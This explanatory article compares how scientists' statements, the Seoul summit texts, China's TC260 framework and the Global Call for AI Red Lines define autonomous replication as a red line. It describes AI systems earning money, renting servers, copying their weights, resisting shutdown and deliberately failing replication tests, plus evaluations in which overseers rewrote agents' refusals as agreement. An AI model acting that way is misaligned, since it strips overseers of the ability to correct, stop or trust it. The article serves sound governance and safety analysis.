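# How Chinese and Western AI red-line texts define autonomous replication

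## What is autonomous replication, and which texts treat it as a red line?

An AI system replicates autonomously when it makes a working copy of itself without a human doing the work or, in some definitions, without a human's approval. Most Chinese texts call this 自我复制, "self-replication". Since 2023, scientists, governments and AI companies in China and the West have all named autonomous replication as something to prevent, but they mean different things by it. Some count any copying without permission, while others mean a system that earns its own money, rents its own computers and is hard to switch off.

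### What a copy consists of

Copying an AI system means copying files and running them somewhere. The most important file holds the model weights, the numbers that training produces. A language model by itself only generates text, so developers surround it with ordinary software, called the agent scaffold, that lets it act. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical scaffold, which sends the model a goal and a list of possible actions. The model writes its next action, and the scaffold carries it out on a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one), for instance by running a command or opening a web page. The scaffold then adds the result to the prompt, and the cycle repeats. A working copy needs the weights, the scaffold, and a machine with enough memory and processing power for both.

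Engineers routinely rent a server, transfer a model's files to it, install the supporting software, start the model and check that it responds. One task in the 2023 tests asked an agent to do this with GPT-J, a small model that anyone may download, on a rented Amazon server. Large models are harder to set up. *Autonomous replication and adaptation*, an informal note by a researcher on the same team, points out that a system's weights may need sophisticated engineering just to load into memory. The note suggests a comparatively simple test in which the model is too big for one graphics processor and the agent must spread it across eight.

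To copy itself, a system also needs access to its own weights. The agents in the 2023 tests lacked that access because they used GPT-4 and Claude through the companies' online interfaces, and the weights were on the companies' machines. Installing GPT-J therefore served as a stand-in for self-copying. To actually copy itself, an agent of this kind would first have to steal its weights or get them from someone. This obstacle doesn't exist for open-weight models, because their weights are public.

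Companies routinely run many copies of a popular model at once, and this is not a concern in itself. A copy becomes a concern when it runs on a machine that the operator does not control, because the operator cannot switch off its server, withdraw access to it or retrain it. This would be one route to loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Kinniment and colleagues argue that anyone assessing a system that can spread this way has to ask what it might do with years of running time and thousands or millions of copies. The copies could pay for more copies, train themselves further or improve their scaffold, and even crude harms such as blackmail and ransomware become serious at that scale. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by members of its council on the future of AI, likewise warns that self-replication undermines human control,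 particularly where systems evade shutdown. These arguments concern what could follow from the capability, and their weight depends on how long such copies could keep themselves running.

### Five elements that definitions combine

Definitions of replication draw on the same five elements and combine them differently:

- Making a copy. The system installs its weights and scaffold on another machine, or starts a second instance, and the copy works.
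- Acquiring resources, meaning money, computing power or access to accounts and machines.
- Adapting or improving, from getting round an obstacle to training a more capable version.
- Resisting shutdown, whether by hiding or by making itself hard to stop.
- Acting without human approval. Some drafters write this in as an approval clause, words that exempt replication a human has allowed.

In practice, some of these elements can easily occur without the others. If an engineer tells an agent to start a second instance of itself on the company's own server, the agent has made a copy but done nothing else on the list. A system that stays on a single server can acquire resources by earning money and resist its operator's attempts to shut it down, all without copying anything. If a thief copies the weights, a human has made the copy and the event is a theft, though what the stolen model does afterwards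 has to be judged separately.

Autonomy is also easy to confuse with approval. "Autonomously" describes who does the work, not who allowed it. In the example, the engineer approved the copy and the agent then made it unaided. This is autonomous replication if the definition depends only on who does the work, but not if it also requires that the copy be unapproved.

### The 2023 definition

The wider notion comes from ARC Evals, the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center and now the independent evaluator METR. Before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI gave the center early access to look for signs of power-seeking. According to OpenAI, the center specifically tested whether the model could both autonomously replicate and acquire resources. On its early home page, ARC Evals used "autonomous replication" to mean the ability to survive on a cloud server, obtain money and computing power,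 and use them to make more copies.

Kinniment and colleagues, writing for the team later in 2023, added adaptation and named the result "autonomous replication and adaptation", or ARA. On their definition a system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can do all of the following on its own:

- make money, for example by freelance work or cybercrime;
- turn money or other resources into more computing power;
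- install its weights and scaffold on new systems, and improve itself;
- notice when a strategy is failing and try a different one.

The team combined these abilities because they were concerned with how to limit what a system could do. An operator normally sets that limit by deciding how many copies run, on what machines and for how long. A system with all four abilities could remove it by earning money, buying computing power, and running more copies of itself that earn more money. Its ability to adapt would let it continue when a website closed or an account stopped working. A system that can copy itself but has no income stops when it can't pay for its servers, so copying alone would have been a poor warning sign for the danger the team had in mind.

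ARA does not require a system to steal its own weights or otherwise escape its developer. The team wanted a measure that would still be useful after a leak or theft, when the system might have easy access to its weights and malicious people could train it further for the task. The definition also has no condition about approval, which makes sense for a measure of ability because permission does not change what a system can do.

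Resisting shutdown is not among the four abilities, and its place in the concept varied even among colleagues in the year they coined the term. ARC Evals' home page paired replication with resistance to shutdown when explaining why the damage could be so hard to limit. The informal note adds staying hidden from law enforcement or holding out against "even somewhat serious" attempts at shutdown. According to the note, no laboratory can test directly whether a system would avoid being shut down or go on to amass billions of dollars, so its threshold is only a few copies and a plausible degree of resilience.

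ARC Evals thought that if a developer could show that a model was unable to replicate autonomously, that would be a simple, checkable argument that the model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. For models that could replicate autonomously, it tentatively suggested requirements on security against theft, monitoring and reliable behaviour, but did not propose a ban.

### Red lines, thresholds and the things they apply to

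A red line is a behaviour, capability or use that must never occur or be allowed. The FAQ of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a 2025 campaign for an international agreement, defines red lines as prohibitions on things too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances". One example, from the World Economic Forum's list, is "AI systems must not autonomously create copies of themselves".

A threshold is a level of capability or risk at which a developer or government must add safeguards or stop. For example, a developer might decide to guard a model's weights more closely and monitor how customers use it once the model can install itself on rented servers. The company can still sell a model that crosses this threshold. In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the British and South Korean governments announced, however, companies promise not to develop or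 deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds. Such a threshold works much like a red line until an adequate safeguard exists.

A rule can also concern a capability, a propensity or an act:

- If a tester gives a model the tools, tells it to copy itself and it succeeds, the model has the capability.
- If the tester gives it an unrelated job and it starts copying itself unprompted, that is evidence of a propensity.
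- If a copy it made is running on an outside server today, there has been an act, whatever the tests predicted.

Showing that a system can replicate takes different evidence from showing that it would. Kinniment and colleagues tested only capability. When an agent refused a step, a human overseer rewrote the refusal as agreement and let the run continue. In one run, a simulated attempt to steal a student's password by email, the overseer did this ten times, for about 6% of the agent's actions. Such runs help show what a system could do for someone who had removed its refusals, but they reveal very little about what it would do unasked.

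The choice also affects how clear a red line can be. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that self-replication suits a red line better than "power-seeking" does because it involves identifiable actions and outcomes. This argument is persuasive for acts, since an investigator can look for a running copy, but weaker for capabilities, which come by degrees. The 2023 definition reflects this difficulty in the phrase "to the extent that", which leaves open how much ability is too much.

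### The texts

The scientists' statements come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), meetings of senior Chinese and Western researchers. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which lists replication as the first red line. According to *AI Safety in China #13*, 24 experts signed, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao and the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying. Six months later in Venice, in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, participants asked developers to demonstrate to their national authorities that their systems would not cross such lines. Yao and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University also took part in that meeting, according to the organisers' *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness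 to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). IDAIS's London statement of April 2026 deals with cyberattacks and biological misuse and has no clause on replication. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces it in full.

Governments and companies took up the matter at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu.ai (now Z.ai), accepted the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, and others joined later. The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) followed a day later. Chinese representatives took part in the summit discussions, but the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* does not list China among the signatories. Zhipu.ai's acceptance of the company commitments therefore doesn't show that the Chinese government accepted the ministers' wording.

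China's official text is the AI Safety Governance Framework, published by TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls TC260 the country's most influential AI standards body. TC260 has issued three versions of the framework. The law firm Haynes Boone, in *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*, describes the first, *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), as non-binding guidance. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* summarises the second. TC260 worked on the third, and latest, with research institutes and companies under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

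The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* does not specify any red lines, and its organisers mention self-replication only as an example. Its Chinese signatories include Yao, Xue, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Z.ai.

Developers' own policies form a separate group, which includes Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, and the frameworks and pledges of Chinese laboratories and industry bodies. Each company writes and revises its own, so a quotation from one is of little use unless it identifies the version. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. They add that most risk management remains voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to make some practices legal requirements.

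| Text | Date | Issued or signed by | Chinese participation | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARA definition (Kinniment and colleagues) | 2023 | ARC Evals | No | None; research report |
| IDAIS statement, Beijing | March 2024 | 24 scientists and governance experts | Yes, as individuals | None |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May 2024 | 16 companies at first, more later | Yes: Zhipu.ai | Voluntary |
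| AI Seoul Summit ministerial statement | 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Attended, did not sign | Political declaration |
| IDAIS statement, Venice | September 2024 | Scientists and governance experts | Yes, as individuals | None |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0 | September 2024, 2025 and 2026 | TC260 | Chinese official text | Guidance |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | September 2025 | Over 300 public figures and 90 organisations | Yes: individuals, institutes and Z.ai | None; appeal to governments |
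| Developers' own policies | Revised repeatedly | Individual companies and laboratories | Yes, for the Chinese ones | Mostly voluntary |

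## What do the joint statements by Chinese and Western scientists forbid?

Chinese and Western scientists set a red line on replication at the second IDAIS meeting, in Beijing in March 2024. Under the heading "Autonomous Replication or Improvement", they ruled out any system that would "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The rule covers exact copies and also the creation of "new AI systems of similar or greater abilities".

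### The Beijing clause, phrase by phrase

The words "able to" set a limit on capability, so a model that could copy itself crosses the line even if it never has. The red line on power seeking instead concerns a system that would "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence", so a system has to act before it crosses that line. The statement doesn't explain this difference, which may be an accident of drafting.

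The clause restricts what a system is able to do but exempts approved copying, which is awkward because a system with the skill to install its weights on another server has that skill with or without approval. Taken literally, the clause lets developers comply only by building systems that lack the skill or by preventing systems from using it, for instance by keeping a system's weights where it can't reach them. The second option is more realistic for a company that runs its model on its own machines, but it doesn't work for an open-weight model.

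Under the Beijing clause's "copy or improve" wording, either act is enough, whereas ARA requires several abilities together. An agent that rewrites its own scaffold to work better has improved itself, even if it never leaves the server it started on.

"Approval and assistance" can be read in two ways. If a system needs both, the engineer's agent that makes an approved copy unaided crosses the line, because it had no assistance. If the clause prohibits copying only by systems that have neither, the agent is allowed. But so is a system that copies itself against its operator's wishes with a thief's help, which the scientists can hardly have wanted. The stricter reading is therefore more likely, though it prohibits a good deal of harmless automation. The statement also leaves open what counts as approval, such as whether one general permission covers every later copy.

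The phrase "similar or greater abilities" extends the clause well beyond copying. A system that designs and trains a more capable successor violates the clause even if the two share no weights. Creating a weaker system seems to be allowed. An agent could train a small model and spread it across the internet without making either an exact copy of itself or a system of similar ability. This is a real gap in a rule about systems that spread, because small models can run on far more machines than large ones.

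### Resources, deception and shutdown

The clause sets no condition about money, computing power or survival. The statement covers some of these matters in its other four red lines, on power seeking, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and deception. A system that earned money and rented servers for its copies would probably cross the power-seeking line. However, that line refers to power and influence rather than resources, and someone would have to decide how much of either is undue. If the system could steal the money online, the cyberattack line would apply once the losses were serious.

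The deception line forbids systems that can consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they can cross the other lines or how likely they are to do so. A model that could reliably fail replication tests on purpose would therefore cross this line. No red line in the statement covers resisting shutdown.

The replication clause covers little of survival, which is central to ARC Evals' concept, but it covers improvement broadly. A model that can start one extra copy but cannot pay for the server crosses the Beijing line, though it is far from ARA. A regulator can therefore act before a system shows every element of the danger, but the line also forbids systems that pose very little danger.

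The participants called their list of red lines non-exhaustive and promised to build on it at later meetings. They wanted researchers to develop tests for each line before there was a meaningful risk of anyone crossing it. They put the burden on developers to show, by experiment, quantitative guarantee or mathematical proof, that their systems would stay within the lines. Under their proposals, governments would register large models and training runs, and a country's access to global markets would depend on whether its rules met a common standard.

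On the second day the scientists took the proposal to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the Chinese developer 01.AI. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), but this does not amount to adopting the proposal.

### Oxford, Venice, Shanghai and London

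Copying had already come up at the first dialogue, near Oxford in October 2023, but as a problem for whoever has to switch a system off. Participants recommended red lines that would trigger "immediate termination of an AI system — including all copies", but did not write any of the lines. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, prints the statement in English and Chinese. The two versions agree on shutting down copies: the Chinese reads 该系统及其所有的副本须被立即关闭, "the system and all its copies must be shut down immediately". They differ slightly on what developers owe regulators. In the English version, developers demonstrate to regulators' satisfaction that a system will not cross the lines. The Chinese version adds that they do this to obtain the regulator's approval, which is a little closer to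 licensing.

The copies in the Oxford statement may well be ones that people made, since its signatories also wanted governments to register "open-source copies and derivatives" of powerful models. But shutting down every copy requires knowing where they all are, which would be much harder if a system replicated on its own. This is a plausible reason for the Beijing statement to forbid autonomous replication, though neither statement gives it.

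The Venice statement of September 2024 includes replication only by reference, in a request to developers that mentions red lines "such as those defined in the IDAIS-Beijing consensus statement". It also proposes early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model "may cross or come close to crossing a red line". This seems inconsistent with the Beijing statement, where the ability to replicate is itself the red line. The two statements are compatible if a high score on test tasks is treated as a warning that a model may be able to replicate. Otherwise, the red line has moved from what a system can do to what it does. The Venice statement doesn't make clear which reading is intended.

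A model above an early-warning threshold would face closer scrutiny, and states could require independent experts to approve the developer's safety case before any further training or deployment. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe. The official Chinese translation, in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024), has the same reference to the Beijing lines but is looser about when developers must make their case. The English summary of the proposal requires this before they deploy a model, and the matching Chinese sentence omits the timing.

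The Shanghai dialogue of July 2025 was about deception and human control. The organisers' summary, in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*, mentions "Global Verifiable Red Lines" for actions that AI must never take and an international body to coordinate standards, but it does not mention replication. The word "actions" suggests that the limits apply to what AI does rather than what it is able to do. A Chinese news report by 古 (2025), *“AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家*, likewise says the Shanghai meeting was about alignment and control, whereas the Beijing meeting was about drawing lines around AI risks.

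The London statement of 2026 leaves out replication. Its signatories want governments and developers to agree on thresholds for cyberattack capability that would trigger testing and delay a release. Loss of control appears only in the closing lines printed by Tsinghua AIR, as one of the "broader set of risks ahead". The urgency of the cyber threat explains the omission better than a change of leadership would. The participants expected non-state groups to gain some state-level attack capabilities within a year. The four scientists who convened the first dialogue, Bengio, Yao, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua, all signed again, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

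### Who signed the Beijing statement

IDAIS lists 24 signatories for Beijing, 13 of them from China. Most of the 13 were academics or heads of research institutes, including Yao, Xue Lan, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Four came from business: Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu AI; Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance; Tian Tian, chief executive of the safety company RealAI; and the investor Edward Tian. Fu Ying was the only former senior diplomat.

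The other 11 worked in North America, Britain and Singapore, nearly all at universities or non-profits. They included Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Dawn Song of Berkeley and the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. None represented OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, so the leading model developers on the Beijing list were all Chinese.

Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed both the Venice and Shanghai statements. Two staff members of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, also signed the Shanghai statement, as did Xudong Pan of Fudan University, who tests models for self-replication. The signatories make the statements more influential within their own institutions, but they could not commit a government or, in most cases, a company.

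### The Global Call and its examples

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* had a far wider group of backers. The Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa announced it at the United Nations in September 2025, according to CeSIA (2025). CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, manages the campaign with another non-profit, The Future Society. The signed text calls on governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026 but does not list any. The closest it comes to mentioning replication is a warning that human control will become harder to exert.

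The *Global Call* FAQ, on the campaign's website, gives as its replication example a ban on developing and deploying systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". The ban would bind the people and companies that build or deploy AI systems. The organisers imagine a treaty, national laws and an inspection body to enforce such bans, but none of these exists yet for the replication ban.

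They credit the example to "high-level Chinese and US Scientists", and it is plainly based on the Beijing clause. They dropped the word "assistance", which removes the question of whether a system with permission may copy itself unaided. They also limited the example to significant improvement. Finally, they left out the extension to new systems of similar ability, so whether a model that trains a separate successor is "improving itself" is open to argument.

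Each restatement of the idea has shifted it a little:

| Version | Words for the conduct | What it limits | Exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement, IDAIS | "copy or improve itself" | What a system is able to do | Human approval and assistance |
| Organisers' summary, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* | "autonomously replicate, improve" | Development of systems that can do it | None |
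| World Economic Forum, March 2025 | "unauthorized self-replication" | Behaviour | Authorisation |
| Example in the *Global Call* FAQ | "replicating or significantly improving themselves" | Development and deployment of capable systems | Explicit human authorisation |
| Description of the Beijing statement in the same FAQ | "autonomously replicate or evolve" | Systems that can do it | Human oversight |

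The last row matters because oversight can mean that someone is watching and could step in, while approval means that someone agreed beforehand. An agent that copied itself without asking, on a server its operator was monitoring, would have oversight but not approval. The organisers were only summarising and probably meant no change, but the row shows how easily the condition changes, even among people who want the same rule.

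A separate example, the "termination principle", again covers shutdown. It would prohibit developing systems that people cannot immediately switch off after losing meaningful control of them. A replicating system would break both this rule and the replication rule if it was hard to stop, but at most the replication rule if anyone could switch it off.

Signing the call did not mean endorsing these examples. The organisers write that the campaign "does not focus on endorsing any specific red lines" and that the FAQ may not reflect every signatory's views. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, CeSIA's executive director and a lead organiser, later said that putting a specific line in the text would probably have been "suicidal for the whole project". Even the core team was unsure about the wording, and Segerie thought some versions would do more harm than good.

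This limits what readers can infer from the list of names. On the Chinese side, Yao, Xue and Ya-Qin Zhang signed as Tsinghua professors and Yi Zeng as dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. That institute, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Research Institute and Z.ai also signed as organisations. The Western signatories include Hinton, Bengio and Russell, former heads of state such as Mary Robinson of Ireland, and serving legislators such as the California state senator Scott Wiener.

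Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* highlighted the senior staff of American developers who signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. They signed as individuals, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not on the list of organisations. The Chinese developer Z.ai is on that list, which commits it as a company to the idea of red lines, but not to a specific red line on replication.

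### Does ordinary research count as "improving itself"?

Combining replication and improvement in one red line creates a difficulty, because AI already helps to build AI. A reader commenting on *Global Call for AI Red Lines Signed by Nobel Laureates*, the organisers' launch post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that laboratories use AI to write code, help design hardware, run evaluations and give feedback during training. Even training one model on another's outputs could count as a kind of self-improvement.

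The reader asked whether the red line would then have to cover only fully autonomous self-improvement. If so, a laboratory could comply by having a person approve the AI's decisions without scrutiny, and the reader doubted that this would slow progress much. The proposed alternative was to draw the line at a dangerous level of capability, measured by how well agents manage long real-world jobs such as running a small business.

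The exemptions deal with the first half of this objection. When engineers direct the research and do part of it, the AI has both human approval and assistance, so the work stays within the Beijing clause as long as the models could not carry it on alone. Rubber-stamp approval is a harder problem. Under the FAQ's wording, a company that authorised its models to build their successors could argue that it had complied, however little its staff did. The Beijing clause's requirement for assistance is harder to meet this way, though the scientists did not specify how much is enough.

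Segerie responded mostly in replies to other readers. Segerie explained that the self-improvement line is there because a system that improves itself is a precursor to superintelligence, and a ban should apply before superintelligence is reached. When a critic objected that there was no natural place to draw such lines, Segerie replied that an arbitrary threshold is better than none. Nuclear and aviation regulators, for example, might settle on a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year, and the exact figure matters less than having a limit. Segerie added that a technical body could work out the details and update them as the science changed.

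Segerie pointed to a threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as possible wording. One of its tests is whether a model brings about a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. This threshold addresses the worry about ordinary research well, because it measures how fast progress goes rather than whether AI took part. But it leaves out most of the Beijing clause, since it has no exemption for approval and does not cover copying.

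Another reader objected to the copying half because evolutionary algorithms, which breed and select candidate solutions, contain entities that replicate themselves, and people run them every day without harm. Someone replied that copying inside a contained program is different from releasing software that spreads from machine to machine. That distinction is surely right, but neither the FAQ's example nor the Beijing clause includes a condition about where the copy runs. In 2025 Segerie thought that systems could copy themselves in principle, but not yet at full scale on the internet. Segerie was more worried about self-improvement, which Segerie considered close and the truly catastrophic risk.

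The campaign's next text followed that order of priorities. On 24 September 2026, CeSIA and The Future Society, joined by AI Safety Connect, called on governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that do the same in turn. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) does not mention replication, and it omits the earlier approval clause. The limit would hold "until it can be done safely", and governments would set a common threshold that outsiders verify, so a company could not exempt itself by authorising the work. The statement would affect copies only indirectly, through its request for "appropriate shutdown mechanisms" in an international crisis.

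The organisers have not withdrawn the replication example, and they describe their new priorities as the most urgent rather than a full list. By 28 September, 22 organisations and nine individuals had signed. One of the individuals, Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, had also signed the Beijing statement. None of the Chinese scientists or institutions that backed the Global Call was among the signatories.

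## What did governments and companies accept at the Seoul summit?

At the AI Seoul Summit on 22 May 2024, two months after the scientists' meeting in Beijing, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union issued a joint statement. They recognised autonomous replication as a possible source of severe risk but did not forbid anything. The separate commitments that sixteen AI companies made in Seoul the day before do not mention replication.

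### Paragraph 1.4 of the ministerial statement

In paragraph 1.4, the ministers recognise that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". They list getting round safeguards, manipulation and deception, and "autonomous replication and adaptation conducted without explicit human approval or permission" as ways this might happen.

The Seoul ministerial statement mentions replication only as an example of evading oversight, whereas the Beijing statement gives it a red line of its own. The two approaches can lead to different results when a system copies itself without approval onto a server its engineers are watching, since the system has hardly evaded anyone. The ministers' wording could mean that any unapproved copying counts as evasion, or only copying that takes a system out of people's sight or reach.

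The ministers used ARC Evals' term "autonomous replication and adaptation" without defining it. If they meant it in ARC Evals' sense, their example covers only systems that can also support themselves financially. Even in its ordinary sense, the term requires a system to adapt as well as copy itself. A model that can install itself on a second server and do little else therefore crosses the scientists' red line but probably doesn't fit the ministers' example.

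The paragraph also leaves out systems that build other systems, which the G7 governments had included in their Hiroshima code of conduct for AI developers in October 2023. The code, as published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists risks from models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models", and that item has no exemption for approved copying. All seven G7 countries signed in Seoul, so they accepted two quite different descriptions of the risk within seven months.

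The ministers' phrase "capability or propensity" is broader than the Beijing clause, which concerns only what a system can do. It also covers a model that tries to copy itself unprompted during a test and fails. In the preceding paragraph of their statement, on chemical and biological weapons, the ministers mention only capability. The distinction is sensible because someone who uses a model to help build a weapon already has the intention, while a system that evades oversight may be acting on a tendency of its own.

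The ministers' approval clause is looser than the scientists'. The scientists wrote "approval and assistance", while the ministers wrote "approval or permission". If an engineer's agent makes an approved copy without help, the ministers' wording exempts it, but the scientists' wording probably does not. The ministers also do not specify whose permission counts. A thief who tells a stolen model to spread has given it explicit human permission, so a literal reading exempts the copying, which the ministers surely did not intend.

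In the rest of the paragraph, the ministers say it is important to gather more evidence about highly agentic systems. They also acknowledge the need to prevent misuse and misalignment, and propose working with developers on safeguards such as meaningful human oversight. Elsewhere in the statement they tie severe risk to the absence of "appropriate mitigations", so they treat the ability to replicate as at most a threshold, not a red line.

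The UK government, which co-hosted the summit with South Korea, shortened the wording in a press release the same day. The release refers to "AI's ability to evade human oversight" and gives replication and adaptation as an example, but it omits propensity and the approval clause.

The signatories included the United States, Britain, India, Saudi Arabia and Nigeria. China attended the ministerial meetings but "is not part of the agreements", according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). The UK government's press release does not explain why. The day before, leaders of ten countries and the EU had agreed a separate text, printed in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), and China is absent from that text too.

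### What came of the promised thresholds

The ministers promised to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify thresholds at which risks would be severe without mitigation, and to define the capabilities that could pose such risks. Their "ambition" was to develop proposals for consideration before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Computer Weekly's headline, *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*, wrongly made this sound like a plan for prohibitions.

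For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, a project involving the OECD, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 specialists in autumn 2024 to respond to 98 statements, and 166 took part. Respondents generally agreed that companies should not set thresholds alone, that outsiders should be able to verify them, and that a company should disclose any breach, but they did not agree on what else it should do after one. The statements concerned how to set thresholds in general, and none proposed a threshold for replication. When the paper came out in August 2025, six months after the Paris summit, Schuett and colleagues still considered it unclear which specific thresholds would be appropriate.

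On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, the OECD and Britain's AI Safety Institute held an official side event. Its programme, *Thresholds for Frontier AI*, cites the ministers' ambition. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a summary of the discussion, compares AI with aviation. The American aviation regulator limits the probability of failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight hour. Some participants thought a similar figure would be hard to set for AI, because the systems keep changing and there is little data on past incidents. Others replied that the nuclear industry was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it.

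The participants observed that developers often set thresholds for autonomy risks, the category that would include replication. But some warned against applying the same standard to every risk, because cybercrime is an established problem and autonomy risks are newer. The summary ends with open questions, including what should happen when a model crosses a threshold.

Governments then left the subject out of the summit's main text. Transformer's *Leaked* had reported that thresholds were "entirely absent" from a draft dated 30 January. The final statement, published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), includes neither thresholds nor replication. The signatories only "note the voluntary commitments" from the earlier summits.

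The hosts' priorities help explain this. The French government wanted to talk more about adopting AI than about its risks, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, and Transformer reported that the summit's chief, Anne Bouverot, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction". The United States and Britain declined to sign, for reasons other than the missing thresholds. The American delegation objected to references to existential risk, environmental impact and a role for the United Nations, according to the European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit*. Twycross (2025), a British minister, explained in a letter to another member of the House of Lords that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance.

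China did not join the Seoul statement that mentioned replication, but it later signed the Paris summit statement, which had no reference to it. This doesn't show that China objected to the replication wording, because the two statements also differ in almost everything else.

### What the companies promised

The UK and Republic of Korea governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. In them, each company agrees to publish its own thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". A company should explain how it chose them and give specific examples of intolerable situations. It may define the thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model.

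The text does not name replication, loss of control or any other specific severe risk. A company could meet every commitment even if its thresholds covered only weapons and cyberattacks. The commitment closest to replication is a promise to protect unreleased model weights with better cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders. These measures mainly defend against theft, though they would also make it harder for a model to copy its own weights.

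Under the company commitments, thresholds should take account of advice from companies' home governments "as appropriate" and align with relevant international agreements that those governments have joined. If the ministerial statement counts as such an agreement, this provision gives companies a reason to consider replication. It would not do so for Zhipu.ai, the only one of the 16 original signatories whose home government had not joined the statement.

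Zhipu.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, had personally signed the Beijing statement, which included a red line on replication, two months before committing the company to the Seoul text, which did not. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Zhang writes of a responsibility to make advanced AI safe and align it with human values, but does not mention replication.

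In the same press release, Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, calls the companies' thresholds "red lines" beyond which development would be unacceptably dangerous "without adequate mitigation". Schuett and colleagues instead define a red line in their survey as a capability that is unacceptable "regardless of mitigations", and they cite the Beijing statement as one of their sources. People who support "red lines" may therefore disagree about whether good safeguards make a dangerous capability acceptable. Yi Zeng, another signatory of the Beijing statement, asked in the press release for "interoperable" thresholds that would protect everyone and not only those who set them, but the commitments contain no mechanism for achieving this.

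The commitments also carry no penalty for companies that break them. When a member of parliament asked in July 2025 how Britain would ensure that companies kept their word, the minister answered that the government expected them to "stand by their agreements" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, was discussing implementation with the major developers. Twelve developers had published safety frameworks by the end of that year. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found the frameworks' commitments too vague to show whether a company had kept them.

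### The leaders' call of September 2026

Governments returned to the issue of controlling AI on 21 September 2026, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). President Alexander Stubb and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, organised the call. According to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), 22 leaders from 20 countries had joined by the launch. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore, and the president of the European Commission. Foreign ministers signed for Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. China, the United States and the Seoul co-hosts, Britain and South Korea, were not on the launch list. Only nine of the 27 countries in the Seoul ministerial statement were on it. The call remained open to other leaders.

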